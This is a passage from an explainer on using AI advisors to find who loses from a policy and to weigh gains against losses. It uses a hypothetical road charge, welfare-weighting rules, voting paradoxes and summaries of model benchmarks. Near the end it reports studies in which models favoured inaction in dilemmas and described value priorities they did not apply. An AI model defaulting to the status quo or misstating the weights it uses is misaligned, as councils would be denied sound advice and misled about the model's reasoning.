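Four households lose, one in each of bands A, B, C and D, and their losses total $1,550. Someone who saw only the averages would also count four losers, but would think they were the two households in A and the two in B, with total losses of $600. Two of those four households actually gain.

Grouping the households differently might show more. If the households that gain are the ones near a station, a table with two rows would show an average gain of $590 near a station and an average loss of $210 elsewhere. An advisor should therefore work out what causes the losses before choosing the groups. Income may have little to do with who drives at rush hour, even though it is a natural choice because people care about poverty.

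Official analyses often report only averages. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* reports, for example, that the poorest tenth of British households will on average receive over four times as much in public spending as they pay in tax. That figure is useful background on the whole system, but a minister can't use it to work out how many of those households a new measure would hurt. In its analysis of the Senate's 2017 tax plan, ITEP found that every income group would get a tax cut on average, while some households at every income level would pay more.

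According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Share of Taxpayers Would See a Tax Increase*, the Joint Committee estimated how many taxpayers would pay more, pay less or see little change in 2019 under the same plan, and found that most of those with the lowest incomes would see little change. Counting taxpayers in each group shows whether a small average change means that nobody's taxes change much or that large gains and losses cancel out.

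To count losers, an analyst needs a microsimulation model, which calculates a policy's effect on each household in a survey separately. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (2026), a review of such studies, describes the usual parts as data on each household's spending and a calculator that applies the tax to it. Some models also let households respond by buying less. Analysts can add other models to cover bigger changes, such as replacing a car, or to work out what happens when the government returns the revenue.

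For the road charge, the city could start with a travel survey. It would calculate what each household would pay under X for its current trips and subtract the value of the time saved. It would then repeat the calculation with fewer trips for households that could change their habits. For each group that matters, the city could report how many households lose, their typical loss and the largest losses.

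### Losses without a price, and people who can't answer

A charge could also make a street noisier or make it harder for someone to visit a sick parent. Under the Green Book, officials put a money value on effects where they can and describe the rest in numbers or words. It includes methods for estimating how a change affects life satisfaction. Studies of life satisfaction find that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, even after allowing for their lower income, so a policy that puts someone out of work takes away more than their wages.

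When nobody knows what a loss is worth, an advisor can calculate how large it would have to be to change the result. The Green Book calls this a switching value. Z creates a total gain of only $20 a year for the five households. If it also sent traffic past their homes, and each household would pay just over $4 a year to avoid the noise, the gain would be wiped out. The same noise would barely reduce X's total gain of $950, but it would still be a loss for the people who heard it.

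Future residents can't answer a survey. Suppose the city paid for Y's benefits by borrowing, and the people living there in 30 years had to repay the loan. Analysts usually discount later costs, counting them for less the further away they are. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, officials multiply each year's costs and benefits by a factor that shrinks with time. At an illustrative rate of 3 percent, a $1,000 repayment in 30 years counts as about $412 today.

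One reason for discounting is that people generally prefer to receive benefits sooner and pay costs later. That makes sense when a household compares its own money now and later, but the future residents who will repay the loan never agreed to it. The advisor can give the discounted figure for comparing options, alongside the full $1,000, the year it falls due and who will pay it.

Children and people with severe dementia can't easily answer either, and some people who would lose have already moved away. School records, health data and population forecasts can show that such groups exist and how a policy might affect them, but are little help in judging how much those people would mind.

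### How well AI systems find losers

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell whom a policy affects and whether those people gain or lose. Its dataset, Policy-Cast, contains 1,260 AI policies, such as bills and regulations, and 711 published expert analyses. In one test, a model read a short summary of a policy and picked the groups the policy would materially affect. In another, the model received a list of affected groups and predicted whether the policy would benefit or harm each one.

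The main comparison used 12 broad groups, such as model developers, and 644 policy records from 2024 onwards. The team scored each model's choice of affected groups with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses affected groups or names unaffected ones. To score whether a model correctly identified benefit or harm, the team averaged the F1 scores for the two answers. This kept a model from doing well by always giving the more common answer, which would have been right 62 percent of the time but scored only 0.38.

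| Model | Choosing affected groups | Share of affected groups found | Benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | not reported | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on earlier policies | 0.62 | not reported | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 69% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3, shown similar policies | 0.42 | 52% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, shown similar policies | 0.43 | 79% | 0.66 |

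Every model was better at judging benefit or harm than at choosing the affected groups. Qwen2.5-72B found 90 percent of the affected groups, but its low score implies that only about one in four of the groups it named were actually affected. Showing it similar past policies raised its score slightly but made it miss twice as many affected groups. That is a bad tradeoff for an advisor trying to find who loses, because an official can quickly cross a wrong group off a list but may never think of a missing one.

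People find the first task harder too. Two annotators labelled 90 organisation-policy pairs as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain, and disagreed on 25. Only two of those disagreements were between benefit and harm.

The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current one would probably score higher. The labels are a more lasting problem, because they record what analysts and researchers thought a policy would do, or what a model extracted from documents, rather than how well off anyone was afterwards. Many of the affected parties are organised interests such as chipmakers and AI companies, which have staff to explain their losses to analysts. About 95 percent of the effects that Le and colleagues collected automatically were benefits, so a system that learned only from such records would have very few examples of losers. Le and colleagues also found that asking a model about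 all the groups at once worked better than having it play each group separately.

Policy-Cast's tests also leave out the size of a loss, which depends partly on how people respond. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 32 prediction tasks from six American household surveys. Some tasks involved predicting how households responded to real events, such as the 2008 stimulus payments or a job loss. On the tasks about policies and shocks that had numerical answers, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had 13.6 percent less error than a simple guess that the household would not change.

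Across all the numerical tasks, Fable 5.1 reduced the error by 12.2 percent, while a standard statistical method trained on past data for each task reduced it by 19 percent. The language models also guessed consistently too high on some tasks and too low on others. Such errors don't cancel out when an analyst adds up many households, as random errors tend to. Huang and colleagues then trained a small open model on the surveys and combined 16 of its predictions for each answer, which cut its numerical error by 24 percent, enough to outperform the strongest of the 13 models. The small model also improved on the policy tasks, which they had left out of its training.

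In both studies, a small model with the right training beat much larger ones without it. For now, a city should use a general chatbot to suggest which groups might lose, and a microsimulation or a trained statistical model to estimate how much. The chatbot can help write the code for those models.

Benefit rules can introduce another error. If Y paid A a $200 rebate and the welfare office counted it as income, A's benefits might fall, offsetting part of the rebate. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models help people with SNAP, the main American food assistance programme. The best model on 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 77 percent. That is too low to rely on when deciding whether a poor household gains or loses, so someone should check the model's answer against the rules.

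### Asking the people who would lose

Even a correct estimate of a loss doesn't show how much the loss matters to the person who bears it. Officials often guess at this or rely on a survey of the general public. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well these methods work when a government wants AI to decide welfare claims. The AI would be faster than public servants but would wrongly deny more people.

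The study included 3,249 people in three samples. The first was 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, of whom a fifth received welfare. The second was 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, a major welfare benefit. Both samples rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle a claim, given different combinations of speed and accuracy. The third was 800 Americans, half of them claimants, who chose between pairs of AI programs.

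On average, people in the first sample accepted an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful denials for each week saved, and people in the British sample accepted 5 points. Claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the first sample and 5.7 in the second. In the third sample, claimants gave wrongful denials about 9 percent less weight than other people did, even though claimants would suffer them, and gave speed only about half as much weight as others did.

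Some participants had to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first sample. In the second, British sample, they overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though participants could earn money for accurate guesses. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the first sample, but their error in the British sample was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Dong and colleagues found no good evidence that British non-claimants guessed better if they knew claimants or had once claimed other benefits.

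Suppose a designer tunes the welfare system to average opinion. Non-claimants outnumber claimants by about four to one in the first sample, so the average is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view but 4.7 points from the claimants'.

The third sample allows a rough estimate of the harm. For each 1 percent cut in waiting time, claimants would accept a relative rise of about 0.2 percent in the rate of wrongful denials, and non-claimants about 0.3 percent. The study assumed that public servants wrongly deny 30 percent of claims. If AI halved the wait, claimants would accept a rate of 33 percent. If one-fifth of the public were claimants, the average rate the public would accept would be about 34.2 percent. A system set to that average would wrongly deny about 12 more of every 1,000 eligible applicants than claimants would accept. The study's rates are rounded, so the true number could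 be quite different, but all of those denials would fall on people who apply.

The gaps in the study are modest and come from online participants' stated preferences, but they are still a good reason to report the answers of the people most affected separately. If the city surveyed 1,000 residents about the policy and 30 of them drove to night shifts, even unanimous opposition from those 30 would move the overall result by only three percentage points.

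### Signs of a failed analysis

A councillor can spot some failures without redoing the work. For example, the list of losers may include only organised groups, such as a haulage association, a drivers' club and the chamber of commerce. These groups may well lose, but they are also the ones that write to the council and appear in the documents an AI system reads. An advisor that lists only them probably didn't look for losers who have no one to speak for them.

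A loss reported only as a total doesn't show who loses or how much each loses. Under X, A loses $200 and B loses $100, but the total would also be $300 if 100 households lost $3 each. The advice should give the number of losers and the size of their losses, preferably also as a share of income. A's $200 is 1 percent of its income, while the $110 that E loses under Z is less than a tenth of 1 percent of E's.

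A single figure with no range is also suspect, because good models produce different estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* ran 11 hypothetical tax changes through both models so that members of Congress could see how the estimates differed. When an effect is small, the range can determine who counts as a loser. The estimate for D under Y is a loss of $20. If that could be off by $30 either way, D might lose as much as $50 or gain as much as $10, and the advisor can't say whether Y has two losers or three.

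## Weighing gains against losses

Once the council knows who would lose and by how much, it still has to decide whether the gains justify the losses. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding, and these lead to different conclusions about the road charge, so an advisor that applies one without telling the council is making the decision for it.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

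Around 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks looked for a way to judge policies with both winners and losers without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Under Kaldor's version of the compensation test, a change is good if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Under Hicks's version, a change is bad if the losers could pay the winners to give it up and still be better off than if it went ahead. *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) points out that neither version requires anyone to pay.

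All three designs pass Kaldor's test against the status quo because their gains exceed their losses. X has gains of $1,250 and losses of $300, Y has gains of $350 and losses of $270, and Z has gains of $170 and losses of $150.

The best argument for the test is that it identifies changes that create more than they destroy, and leaves the separate question of who should get the surplus to the council. The main objection is that compensation doesn't help A unless someone actually pays it. If the city adopts X without paying anyone, A is $200 poorer, and the history of trade aid gives A little reason to expect a payment later.

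The test can also give contradictory results, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose one plan gives household F two parking permits and household G one bus pass, and a second plan gives F one permit and G two passes. Each household would most like one permit and one pass.

Moving from the first plan to the second hurts F and helps G. But if G then gave F a pass, F would have one permit and one pass, which it prefers to the two permits it had under the first plan, and G would be back where it started. F could then pay G a few dollars, leaving both better off than under the first plan, so the move meets the test. Moving back hurts G and helps F. But if F then gave G a permit, G would have one of each, which it prefers to the two passes it had under the second plan, and F would have one permit, as it did under the second plan. G could then pay F a few dollars, leaving both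 better off than under the second plan, so the move back also meets the test.

Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This rule removes the contradiction but leaves the council with no answer about permits and passes. The problem doesn't arise in the road charge table because each effect there is a fixed dollar amount, regardless of who pays whom.

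### Adding up the dollars

With fixed dollar effects and payments that cost nothing to make, a change passes the compensation test exactly when its effects add up to more than zero. The total can also rank the options. If *g*ᵢ is the effect on household *i*, the unweighted sum is

*W* = Σ *g*ᵢ.

X scores 950, Y scores 80, Z scores 20 and no charge scores 0, so X comes first by a wide margin.

Supporters of the unweighted sum usually think each policy should make the total as large as possible, while taxes and benefits should be used to help the poor, since they can do that more cheaply than a road charge can. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) thinks regulations should be efficient and distribute gains and losses acceptably, but he wants analysts to report efficiency and distribution separately and leave the weighing to decision-makers.

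But counting every dollar equally is also a value judgment, and how much people would pay depends partly on their wealth. Suppose E would pay $30 to save an hour of driving, and A, who has less to spend, would pay $6. Thirty hours saved would then count as $900 for E but only $180 for A, even if A needed the time more. Glick and Lozada argue that every definition of efficiency in economics favors the wealthy in some way, partly because each depends on who owns what at the start.

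An unweighted sum is also useless for judging a pure transfer. If the city takes $100 from E and gives it to A, the total is zero, as it would be if the money went the other way. The UK government's Green Book lets officials either count a transfer on both sides or leave it out of the total, but they must still show which groups gain or lose. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who want the United States to exempt tax and transfer rules from the cost-benefit analysis that the White House requires, because they think it often gives no useful guidance.

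### Counting a poorer household's dollar for more

A distributional weight makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. The usual formula is

*W* = Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = (*m* / *y*ᵢ)^η.

Here *y*ᵢ is the household's income and *m* is the median income, which is C's $40,000. The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly a dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 0, every weight is 1 and the result is the unweighted sum. If η is 1, a gain of 1 percent of income counts the same for every household. Each dollar then counts as $2 for A and about 27 cents for E. X does badly by that standard because it costs A 1 percent of its income and raises E's by only 0.6 percent.

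| η | Value of A's dollar in E's dollars | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 950 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 3.35 | 270 | 270 | 122 |
| 1 | 7.5 | −43 | 410 | 177 |
| 1.3 | 13.7 | −249 | 531 | 218 |

X ranks first when η is below about 0.6, and Y ranks first when it is higher. X falls behind Z at about 0.75 and behind the no-charge option at about 0.94. Z never ranks first, whatever non-negative η the council chooses.

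Few councillors have a view about η, but they may have one about the second column. With weights of this form, the choice between X and Y depends on whether a dollar for a household on $20,000 is worth more than $3.35 for a household on $150,000. The value of η at which X and Y tie is fairly robust to errors in the traffic forecast. If E gained $700 under X instead of $900, the tie would move from η = 0.6 to about 0.52.

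The best argument for weights is that most people spend their first dollars on what they need most, so an extra $100 does more for A than for E. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights correct the bias against poorer people in ordinary dollar totals, and disputes the common view that weighting takes too long to be practical.

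Cordes doubts the premise that an extra dollar matters less to a person as their income rises, which he thinks rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence. Even if it is true of each person, a dollar need not matter less to a richer person than to a poorer one. E might have a sick child and a long drive to the hospital, but weights based on income would still discount E's time. On average, though, a household on $150,000 needs an extra dollar less than a household on $20,000 does.

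Weights can also justify wasteful transfers. With η at 1, a scheme that took $7 from E and delivered $1 to A would count as an improvement, though a tax credit could probably get much more of that $7 to A. This is a strong objection if the government will adopt the tax credit, but if it won't, the council's real alternative may be to give A nothing.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

Weighted and unweighted sums both assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this in 1955. His theorem concerns utilities, which are numbers that represent how strongly each person prefers one option to another, including when the options are risky. It has three assumptions:

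1. Each person ranks risky options by expected utility, meaning the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The collective ranking, such as the council's, also follows expected utility.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the collective ranking treats them as equal.

Harsanyi proved that the collective score must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, *W* = Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. By the third assumption, the score can depend only on people's utilities. When there is an even chance of two options, each person's utility is the average of their utilities for the two, and by the second assumption the collective score is also the average of the two options' scores. A score that always averages in this way must be a weighted sum.

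The theorem doesn't supply the weights *a*ᵢ. Setting them requires judging how one person's utility compares with another's, which Kaldor and Hicks hoped to avoid. The theorem also justifies adding up dollars only if an extra dollar raises the score by the same amount no matter who receives it.

Philosophers and economists have attacked the second assumption most. Suppose the city has one free toll pass and two equally deserving households. Many people would rather toss a coin than hand the pass to one of them. But if the two outcomes are equally good, a ranking that follows expected utility can't put the coin toss above either. The economist Peter Diamond concluded in 1967 that anyone who cares about a fair chance should reject this assumption. Amartya Sen separately objected that numbers describing how people choose between gambles may not measure how well off they are. The theorem also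 assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but councillors often disagree about what a road charge would do.

Harsanyi also suggested a thought experiment that makes η easier to grasp. Someone must choose between the designs, knowing they have a one in five chance of becoming each household. If they cared only about average dollars, they would choose X, which gains $190 on average, but if they were more worried about ending up as A, they would choose Y. In this experiment, η measures the chooser's aversion to risk.

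### Priority to the worst off

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but thought people behind the veil would be much more cautious. He argued that society should arrange its basic institutions so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. He didn't mean this as a test for every local policy, but analysts often borrow the rule in the form

choose the option S that maximizes the lowest *u*ᵢ(S).

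A is the poorest household under every option. Its income would be $19,800 under X, $20,000 with no charge, $20,050 under Z and $20,200 under Y, so Y ranks first under the rule. The argument for the rule is that A has the strongest claim to any improvement because it has the least and did little to deserve that position.

The difficulty is that the other households count for very little. A fourth design that gave A $201 and cost each of the others $5,000 would rank above Y, because A would still be the poorest and would be a dollar better off than under Y. Most people who want to help the poor would reject that design.

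Prioritarianism, a view the philosopher Derek Parfit helped develop, is less extreme. Its formula is *W* = Σ *f*(*u*ᵢ), where *f* rises more slowly as people become better off. Everyone's gains count, but the same gain in wellbeing counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. This reason for using weights is separate from the one about needs. A councillor who thinks η = 1 describes how much people benefit from money might still use 1.5, because she also thinks benefits to badly off people matter more.

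### Comparing complaints one at a time

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), objected to adding up different people's gains and losses at all. In his example, a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. With enough viewers, their combined enjoyment would add up to more than his pain. But no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what he is suffering, and Scanlon concluded that the station must rescue him. On this view, the advisor should compare people's complaints one by one and look for the option where the strongest complaint against it is weaker than the strongest complaint against any other.

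If each household's complaint is its loss from the status quo, a rule that minimizes the largest complaint will never favor a reform over the status quo, however bad the status quo is. The largest loss is $200 under X, $150 under Y and $110 under Z, so Z does best among the three reforms. But the rule still favors having no charge, because keeping the status quo causes no losses. A reform that hurt nobody would only tie with it.

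Scanlon's method avoids this because people can also object to the status quo, which would deny A the $200 that Y offers. The next table shows each household's complaint, calculated as the gap between what it gets and the most it could get under any of the four options, first in dollars and then with the weights for η = 1.

| Option | Largest complaint in dollars | Largest weighted complaint |
|---|---|---|
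| No charge | E, 900 | A, 400 |
| X | A, 400 | A, 800 |
| Y | E, 1,000 | E, 267 |
| Z | E, 1,010 | A, 300 |

X ranks first when the amounts are counted in dollars, because every other option denies E at least $900. Y ranks first when the amounts are weighted. The weighted version is closer to Scanlon's view, since he thought the strength of a complaint depends partly on how badly off the person would be. The arithmetic is still only a rough approximation of his view, because he also allowed complaints about unfair treatment, which might not involve any loss of money.

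The standard objection to comparing complaints one at a time is that the number of people affected seems to matter. If one policy costs a single person $200 and another costs a million equally well-off people $199 each, this method favors the second policy. Scanlon accepted that numbers can break a tie between equally strong claims, but that doesn't help when the claims are slightly unequal.

### What official guidance requires

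The 2026 edition of the Green Book allows but does not require British officials to weight costs and benefits with an η of 1.3, which comes from a review of international evidence. If they do, they must show the unweighted figures alongside. For the road charge, with $40,000 as the national median, X's total would be 950 unweighted and −249 weighted, so readers could see that the case for X depends on the weights.

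Analysts also have to adjust incomes for household size before they calculate the weights. If A is a single person and B is a family of four, B probably has the lower standard of living despite its higher income. A group's median income is often uncertain, so the guidance suggests testing a range of weights.

The Green Book has officials routinely discount the gains of future people, partly because those people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Discounting the gains of richer people today is optional, and the guidance uses a different η for it. Cordes breaks Britain's 3.5 percent discount rate down into 1.5 percent for impatience and similar factors, plus 2 percent expected growth multiplied by an η of 1. An η of 1.3 would give 4.1 percent.

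US federal agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first published in 2003 and substantially revised in November 2023. The revision let agencies use weights, with η set at 1.4, and applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Trump administration withdrew the revision in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which Cordes describes as current in a February 2026 article. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise restored the 1992 text of the companion guidance on federal programmes.

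For a choice like the road charge, X beats Y by $870 under the 2003 approach, but with the 2023 weights Y would win by about $890 on the same facts.

In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi (2025) calls the 2003 circular a "neutral framework" that administrations of both parties used. He thinks any Republican administration would probably have revoked the revision, because its changes made it easier for regulations to pass. Weights alone don't always make it easier, since in the example they help Y but turn X from the best option into the worst.

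The 2003 circular requires agencies to describe separately how costs and benefits fall on groups of particular concern, but Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* reports that agencies rarely do this in any meaningful way.

The two sides of this dispute disagree less in practice than in theory. Cordes, who reviewed the draft revision for OMB and opposed its near-endorsement of weights, wrote that agencies using them should at least present the unweighted result first. Britain's Green Book already requires both weighted and unweighted results. An AI advisor can present both with little extra work, and can also report the switching value of η, at which the ranking of the options changes. The Green Book expects officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

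### Values that share no scale

So far every effect has been in dollars. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that some human values conflict and can't all be graded on a single scale. Suppose the city could enforce its charge with cameras that record every journey, or with cash booths that slow the traffic but record nothing. The cameras would save each household $60 a year. A councillor who cares about both privacy and money might find neither system better.

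That need not mean she finds them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a way to check, called the small improvement test. Here, the test would raise the saving from $60 to $70. If she had found the two systems exactly equal, the extra $10 would make her choose cameras. If she still can't choose, the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. The tie between X and Y at η = 0.6 is different, since an extra $10 for any household under X would break it.

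Every council that installs cameras has in effect set a value on privacy, which is one reply to Berlin, but a value inferred from the decision afterwards couldn't have helped the council make it. Wang also mentions a minority of philosophers who think one option in such cases is better but people don't know which. If they are right, more analysis might eventually identify it, but if Berlin is right, the advisor can describe the conflict accurately but can't resolve it by calculation.

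Researchers working on organ transplants have dealt with a conflict like this without choosing a single scale. Offering a donor's liver over a wider area gives very sick patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organ and cost more. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules on past data from the US transplant registry. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. For each rule, the team recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how sick the transplant recipients were.

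They then plotted a frontier of the rules that no other rule beat on every measure. Policymakers could discard the rest without deciding how many extra deaths to accept for a fairer geographic spread. The researchers left that decision to policymakers, who would have to make it to choose among the rules on the frontier.

An advisor could plot the road charge options in the same way, but which ones are on the frontier depends on the measures. If the measures are the total gain and the effect on the poorest household, only X and Y are on the frontier, because Y beats both Z and no charge on each measure. Adding the largest loss as a third measure puts all four options on the frontier, because the largest loss is smaller under Z or no charge than under Y. A council that saw only the two-measure chart would not learn that Z spares C a $150 loss. Someone who cares about that loss should therefore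 have a say in choosing the measures before the advisor draws the chart.

Wang argues that AI agents built as optimizers can't recognise a hard choice. A single weighted score always produces a ranking or a tie. A frontier lists the remaining options but doesn't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one, since an option can be on the frontier because of a trivial advantage. A chatbot can write that a choice is hard, and Wang treats language models as a separate case. But if the chatbot then scores each option, the council will probably remember the scores better than the statement that the choice is hard.

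### The weights a model brings

When a model recommends an option, it has to favor some values over others, even if it has no instructions on how to weigh them. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and relationships. Each dilemma had two options, and the models had to pick one without explaining why. GPT-4o had labelled the main value behind each option, and the team sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four broad groups. All three models consistently preferred options representing exploration and growth to those representing benevolence and connection.

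Human checkers accepted 92 percent of the sampled labels, and about the same share of the models' choices stayed the same when the team reversed the order of the options. The finding is still hard to apply to policy. A person asking whether to leave a dull job may simply have better reasons to go than to stay, so choosing "growth" could be good advice rather than bias. The models are also older than those officials now use. Even so, policy advice shares the risk that many people who consult the same few models will all get advice that leans the same way.

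*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared the values that models prioritize in AI systems with those prioritized by 140 people who work on AI and a representative sample of Americans. The eight models with the most consistent answers, out of 23, each picked the five most important of 12 values in 50 separate runs. Their top five matched the AI workers' exactly: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The American public's top five had performance in place of fairness.

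The models' own priorities shifted with the task. They rated performance highest among the values in settings such as medicine and banking, but when they ranked requirements for actual software, the order didn't match the values they had claimed to hold. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the values concern software design, but the mismatch suggests that an advisor asked what weights it uses may not describe the ones it applies.

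Some evidence also suggests that models favor inaction. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models facing moral dilemmas chose to do nothing more often than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. The team traced both tendencies to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Their dilemmas were mostly personal, and nobody has shown that current models do the same with a table of policy effects. A model that did would tend to keep the status quo, for much the same reason as the rule that minimizes losses, and A would not get the $200 from Y.

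A city can test for both problems before relying on a model. To find the weight the model applies, officials can repeatedly ask it to choose between X and Y, changing only E's gain under X. An advisor that counted all dollars equally would switch to X once E gained more than $30. With η at 0.6 it would switch at about $900, and with η at 1 at about $2,600. If the switching point varies widely between runs, the model has no stable weight, and officials should specify one.

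To test for a bias toward inaction, they can describe Y as the charge already in force and "no charge" as the proposed reform, keeping household incomes under each option the same as before and specifying that switching costs nothing. If the model preferred no charge before and now prefers Y, it was favoring whichever option was described as the status quo.

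## Learning what a vote can settle

To apply the rules in the previous section, an advisor needs to know how much each household gains or loses. A council often doesn't know this, and may have only a vote, poll or consultation in which residents say which option they prefer, but not by how much. The council can't always rely on a vote to avoid choosing a value of η, because some votes produce no winner, and others produce one that depends on the voting rule or the order of the votes.

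### A majority against every design

Suppose each household ranks the options by how much money they leave it.

| Household | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Y | Z | No charge | X |
| C | Z | X | No charge | Y |
| D and E | X | No charge | Y | Z |

X beats Y by 3 to 2, with the votes of C, D and E. Y beats Z by 4 to 1, because only C prefers Z. Yet Z beats X by 3 to 2, with the votes of A, B and C. Whichever design the city adopts, a majority would prefer another one. Each household's ranking is consistent, but combining them by majority vote produces a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

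Keeping the status quo of no charge doesn't settle the matter either. It beats Y by 3 to 2 but loses to both X and Z by the same margin.

In a cycle, the order of the votes decides the winner. If the council first votes between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, the final winner is X, and if it starts with Z and X, the final winner is Y. The design left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

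Councils often take a final vote on whether to go ahead at all. Suppose this one compares Z with X, then the winner with Y, and then that winner with no charge. Z beats X, Y beats Z, and no charge beats Y. The city ends up with no charge, although X and Z would each beat it in a direct vote.

A and B could prevent this by voting against their favorite. If they backed Z over Y in the second vote, Z would win and then beat no charge, leaving A $50 and B $40 better off. But anyone who read the record of that vote would wrongly conclude that three households in five prefer Z to Y.

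A statement like "the public prefers X" is therefore incomplete, because three households in five prefer X to Y, but three in five also prefer Z to X. An advisor that reports only one of these facts misleads the council, even though that fact is true.

### What rankings leave out

Y easily beats Z in the vote, but D and E only slightly prefer Y, and C would lose more than any other household would gain. The vote would come out the same even if C's loss were a hundred times as large.

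As Sen (1999) points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, votes contain no direct comparison of one person's wellbeing with another's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the result is one vote for and one against whether a policy takes money from a rich man so that a poor man can eat or from the poor man so that the rich man can buy another Bugatti.

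A vote leaves out the preferences of people who don't take part. Sen gives the example of African Americans, whose interests are poorly represented in US national politics because of lower turnout. If A works nights and misses the road charge vote, Z and X tie at 2 to 2, while X still beats both Y and no charge. X becomes the only unbeaten option because A, the household it hurts most, was absent.

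### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what a good rule would have to do, and settled on conditions that economists now usually state as follows:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a collective ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
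4. The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting between pairs of options meets all but the second.

One can prove the theorem by showing that the first four conditions give one voter all the power. A group is decisive if the collective ranking must put one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, even if everyone else disagrees. The five households together are decisive by condition 3. The next step is to show that any decisive group of two or more households contains a smaller decisive group.

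Suppose A, B, D and E are decisive. They all prefer Y to Z, so the collective ranking puts Y above Z. If it also puts X above Z, D and E have overruled the other three households, who all prefer Z to X. If it doesn't, Z is at least level with X. Since Y is above Z, Y must also be above X, which means A and B have overruled C, D and E.

By condition 4, those two would prevail whenever people divided in the same way over the same two options. Their power also extends to other options. Suppose D and E can put X above Z against everyone else's wishes, and all five households prefer Z to some option W. The collective ranking has X above Z and Z above W, so it must have X above W, even if the other three prefer W to X. Repeating such steps shows that the pair can decide the order of any two options. Applying the same argument within the pair leaves one household with all the power, which condition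 5 forbids. The proof needs condition 1 because it uses rankings that the real households don't have.

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet all five of its conditions in every case, so an advisor can't defend a result just by saying that it came from a fair vote. But the theorem doesn't show that every vote fails, so the political scientist William Riker went too far when he concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

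### When everyone agrees

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that condition 3, which looks the hardest to dispute, can conflict with individual rights. Its example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

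If people may decide what they read, Lewd's choice puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and Prude's choice puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the social ranking forms a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can at once accept all possible rankings, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

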